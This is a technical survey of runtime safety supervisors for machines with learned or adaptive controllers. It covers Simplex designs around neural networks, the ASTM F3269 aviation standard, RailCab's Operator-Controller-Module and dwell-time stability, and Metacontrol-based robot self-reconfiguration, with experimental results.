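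Filters are therefore gentler, but they have to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulties in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The problem is quick to solve if the command enters the machine's equations linearly, but otherwise it's hard to guarantee an answer in time. The filter may find no acceptable command at all when the actuators are near their limits or two constraints conflict. Engineers also have no general method for finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators. Filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the edge turn the constraint on and off. Jäger and colleagues were arguing for Simplex, so their list favours it. Simplex also relies on a model and a state estimate, and a filter interferes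 less where a good barrier function exists.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a blend, a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs, which avoids sudden jumps. But a blend of two safe commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blend may drive straight into it. According to Jäger and colleagues, this makes it harder to prove that a blend is safe.

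### Simplex around neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex around neural networks on two real machines. Each used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran under Linux in one virtual machine, while the other held the decision module, the fallback controller and the only connection to the motors. This is a practical way to meet Sha's demand that faults in the complex software should not reach the simple controller.

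The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and falls over unless the arm keeps moving to balance it. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and an evolutionary algorithm had trained it in simulation. The fallback controller applied a correction proportional to the error. Every 2 milliseconds the decision module calculated *x*′*Px*, scaled so that the edge of the recoverable region was at 1. The fallback controller took over when the value rose above 1 and kept control until the value fell below 0.1. The module also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. In a recorded test, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The fallback controller steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

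Over 10,000 samples, the trip from measurement through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest was just under the 4-millisecond limit.

The pendulum's decision module tested the current state rather than the predicted one, so it switched only after the pendulum had left the estimated recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues acknowledged that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead, but they left this out to save computing time and relied on the true recoverable region being larger than their estimate. When they sampled the edge of the estimated region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, they found no point from which the fallback controller failed. They also reported no such failure in their experiments. These results are decent evidence that the method works for this pendulum, but they don't prove stability,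 which Simplex is meant to guarantee.

The second machine, a wheeled rover, drove a 20-metre corridor course using lidar and a camera. The decision module used only the lidar, which measures distance directly, and divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and the network could drive again only after a person confirmed. The outer two zones work more like a filter than a switch. The researchers set the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor.

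The zones stopped the rover in time when it was heading for a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s, the zones slowed the rover in the bends, and it finished without an emergency stop.

The side zones were a weaker safeguard. Wider zones would have caused many false interventions in a corridor only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers made them smaller, reasoning that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. This made safety depend on a limit in the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover passed the test, but only the front zones had been through a worst-case trial. The network and the decision module also shared one lidar, so an object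 it could not detect would have caused a common-cause failure.

### Recoverable regions built at run time

A fixed recoverable region is small because it has to hold in every situation the machine might meet. Jäger and colleagues studied a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on which way the path bends next. A region valid for all bends contains only the states from which the robot can recover on both the sharpest left bend and the sharpest right bend.

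They therefore calculated a separate region for each narrow range of curvature before the robot set off. The first step finds a small core ellipse in which the fallback controller brings the robot back to the path whatever the curvature. The second step divides the surrounding states into cells and computes bounds on every course the robot could take from each cell. If every course stays within 1 metre of the path and reaches the core within 3.5 seconds, the cell joins the region. If not, the program splits the cell and tries again. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. On the road, the decision module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all of these curvatures.

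The method also allows several fallback controllers. The robot had two, a slow one at 1 m/s that could recover from more states and a faster one at 1.5 m/s that usually recovered sooner. The untrusted controller could stay in control as long as either fallback could recover, and a recovery could start with the slow fallback and switch to the fast one.

In simulations that used the same equations as the design, the researchers reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in every run. With both candidates available, the untrusted controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path, a modest gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the candidates alone.

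The results changed when the robot's behaviour no longer matched the equations. The researchers repeated the steering fault on circular paths, first in a more realistic simulator that included wheel slip and then on the real robot.

| How far ahead the decision module looked | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 period) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
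| 0.25 s (5 periods) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s (10 periods) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s (15 periods) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A rule that had been proved safe let the real robot stray more than 11 metres from its path. The plant model left out slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensated for these omissions, but the researchers found the right distance by trial, so the real robot's safety depended on testing rather than the proof. The curvature estimate could also be wrong, because smoothing out sensor noise could hide a sharp bend.

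In the final test, the untrusted controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver's recorded commands, and the decision module looked 12 periods ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, with about one brief intervention per run. Three runs is a small sample, and 12 periods lies between a setting that had failed on the circles and one that had worked. Each decision used little of the 50-millisecond period, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst.

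### Neural Simplex: retraining the overruled controller

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains an untrusted controller that fails the check, which ordinary Simplex does not do. The untrusted controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. When it proposes an unrecoverable command, the fallback controller takes over and an adaptation module begins retraining the network. The network still proposes a command in each control period, but the module tests it in a one-step simulation instead of on the machine. The module gives a large penalty for unrecoverable commands and a reward for good ones. The retrained network takes over again when the rule for switching back allows it.

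The penalty was essential. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on corrected commands, replacing each unsafe command with the fallback controller's safe one. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unsafe commands proposed none. The likely reason is that a network cannot learn to avoid mistakes that have been removed from its training data.

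In the main trial, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The decision module intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested the network without supervision from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, because retraining concentrates on the situations in which the network fails.

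They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback controller can only switch the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body, so the decision module has to act well before blood sugar gets too low. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs at first, but in none after 61 updates.

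The later design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) does retrain the network on the fallback controller's commands, because this requires no simulation and so takes less computation. It keeps the samples from the network's first training in the pool, which may be why this retraining works there.

The Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network. Even if the retrained network is worse than the old one, the machine remains safe, provided that retraining cannot alter the decision module, the fallback controller or the recoverable region. The evidence that retraining improves the network comes from experiments, not from the guarantee, and the decision module is still needed because 8 failures remained in the rover trial.

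Retraining also makes the plant model more important. Phan and colleagues assumed that both controllers have access to the machine's full state, and they used the rover's model both to check commands and to grade them in training. If that model overestimates braking power, the network learns to drive in states that are recoverable only in the model, and it triggers fewer interventions. A falling number of interventions is therefore weak evidence of safety unless independent evidence confirms the model. The problem is worse if the decision module is itself a trained model, as in some research designs.

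*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The paper is a research agenda without test results, but it shows that a design from the 1990s is still a default choice for controllers that nobody can verify.

### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

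Aircraft certification normally relies on evidence from the design process that each piece of software will work as intended. Developers often cannot produce this evidence for a neural network or for software bought from another industry. ASTM International's standard F3269 offers run-time assurance as an alternative, in which a certified monitor keeps an uncertified function within safe bounds during flight. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may apply to parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

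The architecture is Simplex with different names and one more component. A safety monitor watches the "complex function" or its effect on the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when something goes wrong. The added component, an input manager, checks data from uncertified sources before the monitor uses them. It is meant to support the first assumption behind Simplex, that the state estimate is correct. On the X-15, it would have had to detect electrical noise before the noise reached the gain adjustment.

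Nagarajan and colleagues, some of whom worked on the second edition, describe two central requirements from its draft. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so if a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, all three need the highest level. Developers must also show that, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit the aircraft from operating in that condition.

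It can be hard to provide a safe recovery function for every situation. A drone might recover by landing at once, which works over fields but not over a crowded stadium, so it would need another recovery function to fly over the stadium or would have to stay away. In return, developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with less re-approval, because the safety case depends on the components around it. The 2021 edition includes worked examples for a machine-learning autopilot and for adaptive flight control with a neural network.

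The standard specifies the components and what developers must demonstrate about them, but it leaves each developer to calculate safe boundaries and integrate the hardware and software. A person may also serve as the recovery function, in which case the delay *T* in the braking formula includes the time the person needs to notice the problem and act.

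## RailCab: a reflective operator between controller and optimiser

Simplex protects a machine from an untrusted controller at the bottom of its software. Engineers at the University of Paderborn in Germany worked on RailCab, a small driverless shuttle that was to carry passengers or freight on demand over existing rails. Its software, by contrast, had conventional controllers at the bottom and a learning program at the top that would keep proposing changes to them. Air springs hold the shuttle's body above the chassis, and ten software-controlled hydraulic cylinders damp its movements in place of shock absorbers, so a bad change to the software can shake the passengers directly.

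*Structured Information Processing for Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems* (Hestermeyer, Oberschelp and Giese, 2004) presents a software structure for such systems called the Operator-Controller-Module. It places a supervisor, the reflective operator, between the controller and the learning program.

### The three levels

The controller repeatedly reads the sensors, calculates commands and sends them to the actuators at a fixed rate. No other level drives the actuators. The controller works in hard real time, meaning a late answer counts as a failure. It can contain several ready-made controllers and a switch to select between them.

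The reflective operator monitors the controller and modifies it, either by changing parameters or by switching to another configuration (a set of controllers and the signal paths between them). It mostly reacts to events, such as a sensor fault. Its small self-model is a state machine that lists the situations the module can be in, the configuration for each, and the events that lead from one to another. The reflective operator also runs some continuous routines, including watchdogs, which raise an alarm when an expected signal stops. It has to keep up with the controller, so it works in hard real time too.

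The cognitive operator at the top learns and optimises. It can test settings on a model of the vehicle without disturbing the real one, or plan and re-evaluate the vehicle's current objectives. In *Architecture and Design Methodology of Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems*, Gausemeier and Kahl name low energy use, comfort and low noise as objectives of a RailCab, and the shuttle may change their relative weights while it runs. The cognitive operator works in soft real time, so a late result causes no failure but loses value, as when the best damping for a stretch of track is found after the shuttle has left it.

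### Who may change what

Hestermeyer and colleagues gave structural rules for these levels. The controller contains every block that acts directly on an actuator, and no other blocks. An engineer who wants to know what can move a cylinder therefore needs to search only the controller.

The cognitive operator cannot affect the controller at all, because its results may be wrong and their timing is unpredictable. An optimiser that takes three seconds on one run and thirty on the next cannot be part of a loop that needs a new command every few milliseconds.

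The optimiser can affect the reflective operator only through events. An event is a separate message, such as "new damping value ready", which the reflective operator can act on at a suitable moment or ignore. If the link were a continuous signal, the reflective operator would need a new value in every cycle and would be left calculating with an old one if the optimiser crashed.

The reflective operator must also be able to keep the module safe without help from the cognitive operator. If the optimiser fails, the ride should at worst become less comfortable or less economical.

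Modules can contain other modules. The suspension is part of the shuttle, the shuttle may be part of a convoy, and each can have its own three levels. Controllers connect only to controllers in the module directly above or below, and reflective operators only to reflective operators. Without this rule, the shuttle's optimiser could bypass its own reflective operator by writing to the suspension's controller.

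The rules fix how a learned result reaches the actuators, but they don't ensure that the result is good. Suppose the optimiser proposes a negative damping coefficient, which would make the cylinders push the body in the direction it is already moving. The proposal arrives as a valid event through the correct channel, so only a check inside the reflective operator, such as a range of permitted values, would stop it. The designers have to write that check. Where several parameters interact, the permitted range may be as hard to calculate as the recoverable region in Simplex.

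Adaptation can also happen below the top level. Hestermeyer and colleagues allowed continuous adaptation algorithms in the reflective operator, and Gausemeier and Kahl put the whole self-optimising process there when it has to meet real-time limits. The reflective operator may then retune the controller continuously, as the MH-96 did in the X-15, with no supervisor between the two within its own module.

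### The active suspension

The suspension has to satisfy two demands that conflict. Passengers want the body to stay still when the track is rough, but the body must rise when the track climbs. Hestermeyer and colleagues compared two kinds of damping. In relative damping, the force opposes movement between the body and the track:

*F* = −*d*(*v*<sub>body</sub> − *v*<sub>track</sub>),

where *d* is the damping coefficient and *v* is vertical speed. Absolute damping opposes all movement of the body, as if a damper connected it to the sky:

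*F* = −*d* *v*<sub>body</sub>.

If a rough track shakes the wheels up and down at 0.1 metres per second while the body is at rest, relative damping exerts forces on the body and absolute damping exerts none. On a gradient of 1 in 50, however, a shuttle travelling at 20 metres per second has to rise at 0.4 metres per second, and absolute damping resists this motion for the whole climb.

The solution was to damp the body against a reference trajectory, the path it ought to follow:

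*F* = −*d*(*v*<sub>body</sub> − *v*<sub>ref</sub>).

On the gradient, *v*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.4 metres per second, so the force is zero when the body rises at that speed. The shuttle receives the trajectory by radio. In Hestermeyer and colleagues' scheme, each section of track has its own program, a track agent, which sends a trajectory to each approaching shuttle. The shuttle later returns a rating of the ride, which the agent uses to improve the trajectory for the next shuttle.

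The most comfortable controller therefore depends on a radio transmission that can fail. When it fails, the reflective operator switches to relative damping. The ride gets worse, but relative damping works on any track and needs only on-board displacement sensors, which measure the gap between body and track.

One fault detector monitors the displacement sensors and another monitors the acceleration sensors. Both check whether readings are plausible and calculate parity equations, which combine several measurements into a figure that stays near zero while the sensors agree. If a detector or one of the underlying modules signals a system failure, the reflective operator shuts off the active suspension and selects a third controller, called "system failure". The reflective operator also contains the procedure for restarting the suspension.

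*Hybrid UML Components for the Design of Complex Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems* (Burmester, Giese and Oberschelp, 2004) works out the switching for the same suspension in more detail, with a different set of controllers. The reference controller uses the trajectory and the body's acceleration, the absolute controller uses only the acceleration, and the robust controller needs neither. A monitor selects a controller according to which signals are available.

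| Trajectory available | Acceleration available | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reference |
| No | Yes | Absolute |
| Yes | No | Robust |
| No | No | Robust |

The monitor regularly requests trajectories from a track registry and stores them. When the shuttle enters a new section, the monitor checks the store and switches away from the reference controller only if the trajectory for that section is missing. A short radio failure between sections therefore has no effect.

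Losing the acceleration signal is more urgent. The controller calculates the body's speed by adding up acceleration over time, so a sensor that wrongly reads 0.1 metres per second squared produces a false speed of 1 metre per second after ten seconds. The cylinders then push against a movement that isn't happening. Burmester and colleagues warned that the absolute controller may become unstable if its sensor fails. Their design switches to the robust controller at once, even in the middle of another change.

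Other changes are gradual. During a cross-fade, the cylinders receive a mixture of the old and new controllers' outputs,

*u* = (1 − *f*)*u*<sub>old</sub> + *f* *u*<sub>new</sub>,

in which *f* rises from 0 to 1 within a set minimum and maximum time. Burmester and colleagues considered this necessary when two controllers have different operating points, because a sudden change would jolt the vehicle. The switch to the robust controller can happen between two calculation steps, since that controller has no internal state to initialise.

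Both designs respond to a trajectory that fails to arrive, but neither describes an event for one that arrives on time and is wrong. This could happen if a track agent has learned from shuttles with faulty sensors. The reflective operator would pass such a trajectory to the controller, so a learned result can influence the cylinders even though no learning program has access to them.

### Block diagrams that can change

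Control engineers usually design controllers as block diagrams. Each block performs a calculation, lines carry signals between blocks, and a group of blocks can form a larger block. This nesting makes the diagram a tree, with calculations at the leaves and groups at the branching points. Ordinary diagrams are fixed, so engineers who want to switch controllers have to run all of them at once and select one output.

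Hestermeyer and colleagues extended the diagram with a block that contains a state machine and a different internal structure for each state. A suspension block might contain the relative damper in one state and the trajectory-following damper in another. Reconfiguration replaces a branch of the tree and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged, as long as the new branch fits the same connections. An ordinary diagram is a block with one state, so engineers can keep their existing methods for the parts that don't change.

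A diagram of this kind must satisfy three conditions to be safe. First, every configuration must be structurally complete, with all its inputs and outputs connected. If the trajectory-following damper starts without a link to the trajectory store, for example, its behaviour is undefined. Hestermeyer and colleagues distinguished designs in which every combination of states is complete from designs in which only the combinations that can occur are complete. The second kind allows more freedom, but it is safe only if the switching logic never produces an incomplete combination.

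The second condition is that the continuous control must be stable in every configuration and during every transition between configurations. The third is that the reflective operators must meet their deadlines, including in emergencies, and never deadlock, which happens when two of them wait for each other. Hestermeyer and colleagues thought a suitable component architecture could essentially ensure the first condition, but called the other two "hardly solvable in general".

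Even the first condition needed extra care, because changing a block can change the order in which the computer must solve the equations. If block A needs B's output in the same step and a reconfiguration makes B also need A's output, neither calculation can start, even though every input is connected. Storing a correct order for every combination of states doesn't scale, since ten blocks with three states each have 59,049 combinations. In *A multi-paradigm approach supporting the modular execution of reconfigurable hybrid systems*, Giese, Henkler and Hirsch (2011) instead analysed which outputs of each block depend directly on which inputs, and used the hierarchy of blocks to build the order piece by piece.

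### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

A suspension might have a soft setting and a stiff one that pulls the body back four times as hard for the same displacement. Either setting alone brings a swinging body to rest. Suppose the body passes through its rest position at 0.10 metres per second with the soft setting active, and the supervisor selects the stiff setting when the body reaches the end of its swing. Without damping, the body would return to its rest position at twice its original speed. If damping removes a tenth of the speed on the way out and another tenth on the way back, it still returns at 0.16 metres per second. The supervisor then selects the soft setting again, and the cycle repeats. After five such half-swings, the body passes through its rest position at 1.1 metres per second. The hydraulics supply the extra energy, but the fault is entirely in the timing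 of the switches.

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time between switches. Each controller *i* has a Lyapunov function *V<sub>i</sub>*, the measure of distance from the target that Simplex designs also use. Suppose that *V<sub>i</sub>* shrinks at a rate of at least *λ* while controller *i* is active, so that after *τ* seconds it is at most e<sup>−*λτ*</sup> times its starting value. After a switch, the new controller's function applies, and its value for the same state may be up to *μ* times as large. From one switch to the next, the measure therefore changes by a factor of at most

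*μ* e<sup>−*λτ*</sup>.

This is less than 1, and the disturbance dies out, if

*τ* > ln(*μ*)/*λ*.

Hafstein and Tanwani (2023) give this condition for linear systems in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*. With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.5 per second, the dwell time must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every four seconds, the measure falls to at most 54 per cent of its value at the previous switch. If it switches every second, the bound grows by a factor of 2.4 each time and does not guarantee stability, although a particular system might still be stable.

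A fixed dwell time conflicts with the suspension's emergency switch, because a shuttle with a dead acceleration sensor can't wait 2.8 seconds before it changes controllers. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that it is enough for switching to be slow on average. In any period of length *t*, the number of switches *N* must satisfy

*N* ≤ *N*<sub>0</sub> + *t*/*τ*,

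where *N*<sub>0</sub> allows for a short burst. A supervisor could therefore switch to the robust controller immediately and make only the return wait. If it always stays with the robust controller for at least 5.6 seconds, the average remains about 2.8 seconds per switch, even if the acceleration signal fails again straight after every return.

The proof assumes that every controller is stable while it is active. The absolute controller no longer meets this condition once its sensor has failed, so the time needed to detect the fault requires its own safety margin. The proof also requires the controllers to share a resting point, but a damper that follows a trajectory and one that follows the track may hold the body at different heights. A cross-fade smooths the change between controllers, but it needs its own stability proof, as any blend of controllers does.

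Long waits also keep passengers on the less comfortable controller, so engineers want the shortest dwell time they can prove sufficient. That time depends on the Lyapunov functions they choose, and a poor choice makes it needlessly long. Andersen and Hafstein (2026) were still comparing ways to construct these functions for linear systems. In 2004, Hestermeyer and colleagues had no general solution for their shuttle and were looking into cross-fading and automatic checks on models that combine continuous motion with discrete switching.

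### Checking the timing piece by piece

Model checking brought more progress on the third condition. A program explores every state that a model of the software can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For real-time software, the model includes clocks, so the rules can contain deadlines. The difficulty is again the number of combinations, which multiplies with each added component.

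*Towards the compositional verification of real-time UML designs* (Giese, Tichy and colleagues, 2003) avoids exploring all of a system's states at once by checking its parts separately. Engineers first describe each kind of communication as a pattern with a few roles, such as the front and rear shuttles in a convoy. A model checker then examines each pattern on its own. It might check, for example, that the rear shuttle never follows at convoy distance while the front shuttle is acting as if it were alone, because the front shuttle might then brake too hard. Next, the engineers check that each component keeps to its role in every pattern it is part of. If the parts fit together according to the method's rules, the results also hold for the complete system.

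Hestermeyer and colleagues called this a preliminary solution that relies on the particular constraints of such machines. It applies to messages, states and deadlines. A model checker can prove that the reflective operator selects the robust controller within 20 milliseconds of a fault signal, but the proof doesn't show that the body will be stable afterwards or that the fault detector will detect the fault.

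The same research group extended the method to reconfiguration in *Modular design and verification of component-based mechatronic systems with online-reconfiguration* (2004), and the method became part of the programme's modelling language, MechatronicUML. Heinzemann's Paderborn dissertation, *Verification and simulation of self-adaptive mechatronic systems* (2015), includes controller exchange as an explicit element of the component model.

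### What the programme built

When Hestermeyer and colleagues published the Operator-Controller-Module, they had already implemented such modules on other platforms and planned next to develop a modelling tool for the reconfigurable diagrams. By 2011, Giese and colleagues had linked a software-engineering tool to a control-engineering tool, and the combined tools could simulate reconfigurable controllers and generate code for them.

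Gausemeier and Kahl describe a 1:2.5 scale RailCab test track. *Examples of Self-optimizing Systems*, a chapter on the programme's applications, also covers test rigs for the drive, the suspension, the guidance system and the energy store. Giese and colleagues demonstrated a switchable controller on a simpler rig, which had two masses joined by a spring and electromagnetic actuators that simulated disturbances. The masses moved only up and down, so the rig left out the sideways and tilting movements of a real shuttle. The demonstration shows how engineers can model such a controller and generate its code, but it cannot replace fault trials like those of the Simplex delivery robot.

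Convoys have stricter timing requirements than the suspension. A shuttle that joins a convoy must switch from holding a set speed to holding a set distance from the shuttle in front. If it is closing at 2 metres per second and the switch comes half a second late, it ends up a metre too close. Anacker, Dellnitz and colleagues (2014) warned in *Methods for the Design and Development* that a design fault or delay in this reconfiguration could cause a crash.

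They also described how an analysis of self-healing, meaning reconfiguration to repair a fault, might lead engineers to change the vehicle itself. In their example, each shuttle has one distance sensor at the front. The software engineers calculate how likely a collision is if the sensor fails or sends bad data. They find the risk too high even with self-healing, so they add a second sensor. The control engineers then have to revise the speed controller to use both readings.

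## Metacontrol: a robot that reconfigures its own software

In RailCab, engineers write new switching logic for each module's reflective operator. Metacontrol is an attempt to make the supervisor reusable. A general program, the metacontroller, does the reasoning using a model that contains everything specific to one robot. Ricardo Sanz, Carlos Hernández and others developed the approach at the Technical University of Madrid, and Hernández later continued the work at Delft University of Technology.

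Engineers normally model a robot's parts and their purposes before building it, but the robot doesn't use that model when it runs. Sanz and colleagues wanted to translate the model into a form that the robot's supervisor could use during operation, so that the engineering model became the self-model. They tested the idea on a wheeled robot that patrolled an office with a laser scanner and a Kinect depth camera. Its metacontroller had an inner loop that kept the software in a given configuration, nested within an outer loop that chose the configuration. When the laser's driver (the program that reads the sensor) failed temporarily, the inner loop restarted it. When the laser itself had a permanent fault, restarting the driver didn't help, so the outer loop chose a configuration that navigated with the Kinect.

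Metacontrol works only if the functional layer reports on its own parts, lets the supervisor replace them, and has more than one way to do a task. If a robot has only one sensor and one navigation program, the metacontroller has no alternatives to switch to.

### The TOMASys model

The model follows TOMASys, the Teleological and Ontological Metamodel for Autonomous Systems. "Teleological" means that the model records what each part is for. In later versions, the model is an ontology, a set of classes, relations and logical rules from which a general-purpose program called a reasoner can derive new facts. The examples in the table come from *SUAVE* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2023), which offers a simulated underwater vehicle as a common test case for such supervisors. The vehicle has to find a pipeline on the seabed and then follow it.

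| Part of the model | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Something the robot can do | Generate a path to search for the pipeline |
| Function design | One way to perform a function, with the components it needs and the quality engineers expect | Search in a spiral at high altitude |
| Component | A piece of hardware or software that a function design needs | Thruster 1 |
| Quality attribute | A property with a value that the robot can require, expect or measure | Water visibility, in metres |
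| Objective | A function that the robot needs right now | Generate a search path for the current mission |
| Function grounding | The function design now serving an objective, with its measurements and status | The high spiral is active, visibility is 2.4 metres, status is "ok" |

Engineers write the first four parts in advance. The system creates objectives and function groundings during the mission.

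The vehicle has three function designs for searching. The high spiral needs 2 metres of visibility, the medium one 1 metre and the low one half a metre. Their expected search performance is 1, 0.5 and 0.25, because a camera higher above the seabed covers a wider strip. One rule compares the measured visibility with the visibility that the active design expects:

if *v*<sub>measured</sub> < *v*<sub>expected</sub>, then status(function grounding) = error.

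Suppose the vehicle is following the high spiral and visibility drops to 1.6 metres. This is below the required 2 metres, so the grounding goes into error. The metacontroller discards every design that needs more than 1.6 metres, which leaves the medium and low spirals, and picks the medium one because its expected performance is higher.

Another rule makes a function design unavailable if it needs a component that has failed. The vehicle's normal way of moving needs all six thrusters, so if one fails, the only design still available is the one that recovers failed thrusters.

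The metacontroller is a fixed supervisor, and its decisions are only as good as the numbers in the model.

### From a measurement to a restarted program

*MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2021) implemented Metacontrol for the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework. A robot's software in ROS consists of many small programs, called nodes, that exchange messages, so replacing a component usually means stopping one node and starting another. The main test robot was a wheeled platform that drove between workstations in a simulated factory. A node called move_base turned the robot's destination and sensor readings into motion commands.

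A later paper on the software tools, by Rezende Silva, Bozhinoski and colleagues (2023), in *MROS*, includes enough code to follow one adaptation from start to finish. An observer node reads the robot's power load *P* and converts it to a normalised energy value:

*E* = (*P* − 0.2) / 4.8.

Suppose a sticky patch of floor raises *P* from 2.6 to 3.4. *E* then rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which exceeds the limit of 0.62 that Bozhinoski and colleagues set. The observer publishes the value on the channel that ROS robots use for diagnostics. The metacontroller enters it in the model, and the reasoner applies the rules, which put the navigation objective in an error state. The metacontroller then looks for function designs that meet the safety and energy requirements and picks the one with the highest score on an application-specific measure of usefulness.

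A configuration file links each function design to a launch file, a script that starts nodes with particular settings. The execution step saves the robot's current destination, kills move_base, runs the launch file for the chosen design, and gives the saved destination to the new move_base. The robot then drives on with a lower top speed. In the factory experiments, each reconfiguration took about 4.3 seconds.

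### The factory experiments

Bozhinoski and colleagues first demonstrated MROS on a two-armed robot that built a pyramid from wooden blocks. When poor light kept the camera from detecting a position marker, the metacontroller switched camera settings. When the researchers blocked one arm, the metacontroller switched to a program that used the free arm and drove the robot's base around to reach blocks otherwise out of range. These demonstrations did not include a numerical comparison.

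The navigation experiment was much larger, with 6,727 simulated runs. The robot had 30 configurations, which differed in their obstacle sensor (laser or 3D camera), top speed, minimum distance from obstacles and control frequency. The researchers started runs from nine of them and compared a robot that kept its starting configuration with one that had a metacontroller. They disturbed the runs in three ways: adding 7, 14 or 20 obstacles that were missing from the robot's map, raising its power consumption by 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and killing the laser's driver. For a run to succeed, the robot had to reach its destination with an average risk level below 0.4, stay within the risk limit for over 95 per cent of the time, and stay within the energy limit for over 90 per cent.

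| | Fixed configuration | With MROS |
|---|---|---|
| Time above the safety-risk limit | 2.50% | 0.96% |
| Time above the energy limit | 2.98% | 1.86% |
| Successful runs, excluding laser failures | 65.2% | 78.5% |
| Successful runs after the laser driver died | 0% | 73% |

The laser result is the most striking, but the fixed robot could not use its camera and was bound to fail. Bozhinoski and colleagues acknowledged that the gains depend on redundant hardware and software, and that the baseline had no adaptive strategy. They concluded that the metacontroller can exploit redundancy where it exists. The experiment supports that conclusion, but a short script that switched to the camera whenever the laser driver failed might have done as well.

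Measuring the percentage of time spent above a limit also favours slower runs. In one plotted pair of runs, the fixed robot took 39 seconds and the adaptive one 56. Both spent 3 seconds above the energy limit, so the adaptive robot's percentage was lower (5 against 8) only because its run lasted longer. The adaptive robot did improve on safety in this pair, spending 1 second above the limit compared with the fixed robot's 4. The fixed robot also succeeded in 71 per cent of runs with a 40 per cent increase in power consumption, but in only 60 per cent with no increase. Extra power demand can hardly have helped, so the groups of runs probably differed in other ways too.

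### SUAVE: thrusters, murky water and a simpler rival

The SUAVE vehicle has 300 seconds to find the pipeline and inspect as much of it as possible. In the published trial, one thruster fails after 35 seconds, and visibility rises and falls between 1.25 and 3.75 metres every 80 seconds. Rezende Silva and colleagues ran the mission 20 times each with Metacontrol, with no supervisor, and with a supervisor that picked configurations at random. With Metacontrol, the vehicle found the pipeline after 107 seconds on average and inspected 51 metres. Without a supervisor, it took 188 seconds to find the pipeline and inspected 31 metres. With the random supervisor, it took 180 seconds and inspected only 4 metres.

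The trial tests how the robot chooses a configuration, but not how it detects faults. A mathematical function generates the visibility readings, and another program reports the thruster failure at the scheduled time. The pipeline detector is also a stand-in. The designers deliberately simplified the mission, and other researchers can replace these parts with real perception.

Neither rival in that trial was a serious alternative to Metacontrol. Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *ROSA*, repeating the mission 100 times with each supervisor. They added a behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions that a program runs through repeatedly) and ROSA, their successor to Metacontrol.

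| Supervisor | Mean search time | Mean length inspected | Reaction to thruster failure | Reaction to visibility change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 s | 33 m | – | – |
| Behaviour tree | 84 s | 63 m | 0.08 s | 0.10 s |
| Metacontrol | 89 s | 61 m | 1.55 s | 0.82 s |
| ROSA | 85 s | 61 m | 1.24 s | 1.57 s |

The three supervisors' mission results are too close to rank, since search times varied by about 30 seconds from run to run. But the behaviour tree reacted 19 times faster than Metacontrol to the thruster failure and 8 times faster to the change in visibility. A delay of a second and a half matters little in water that takes 80 seconds to cloud and clear, though it would matter in a fast car.

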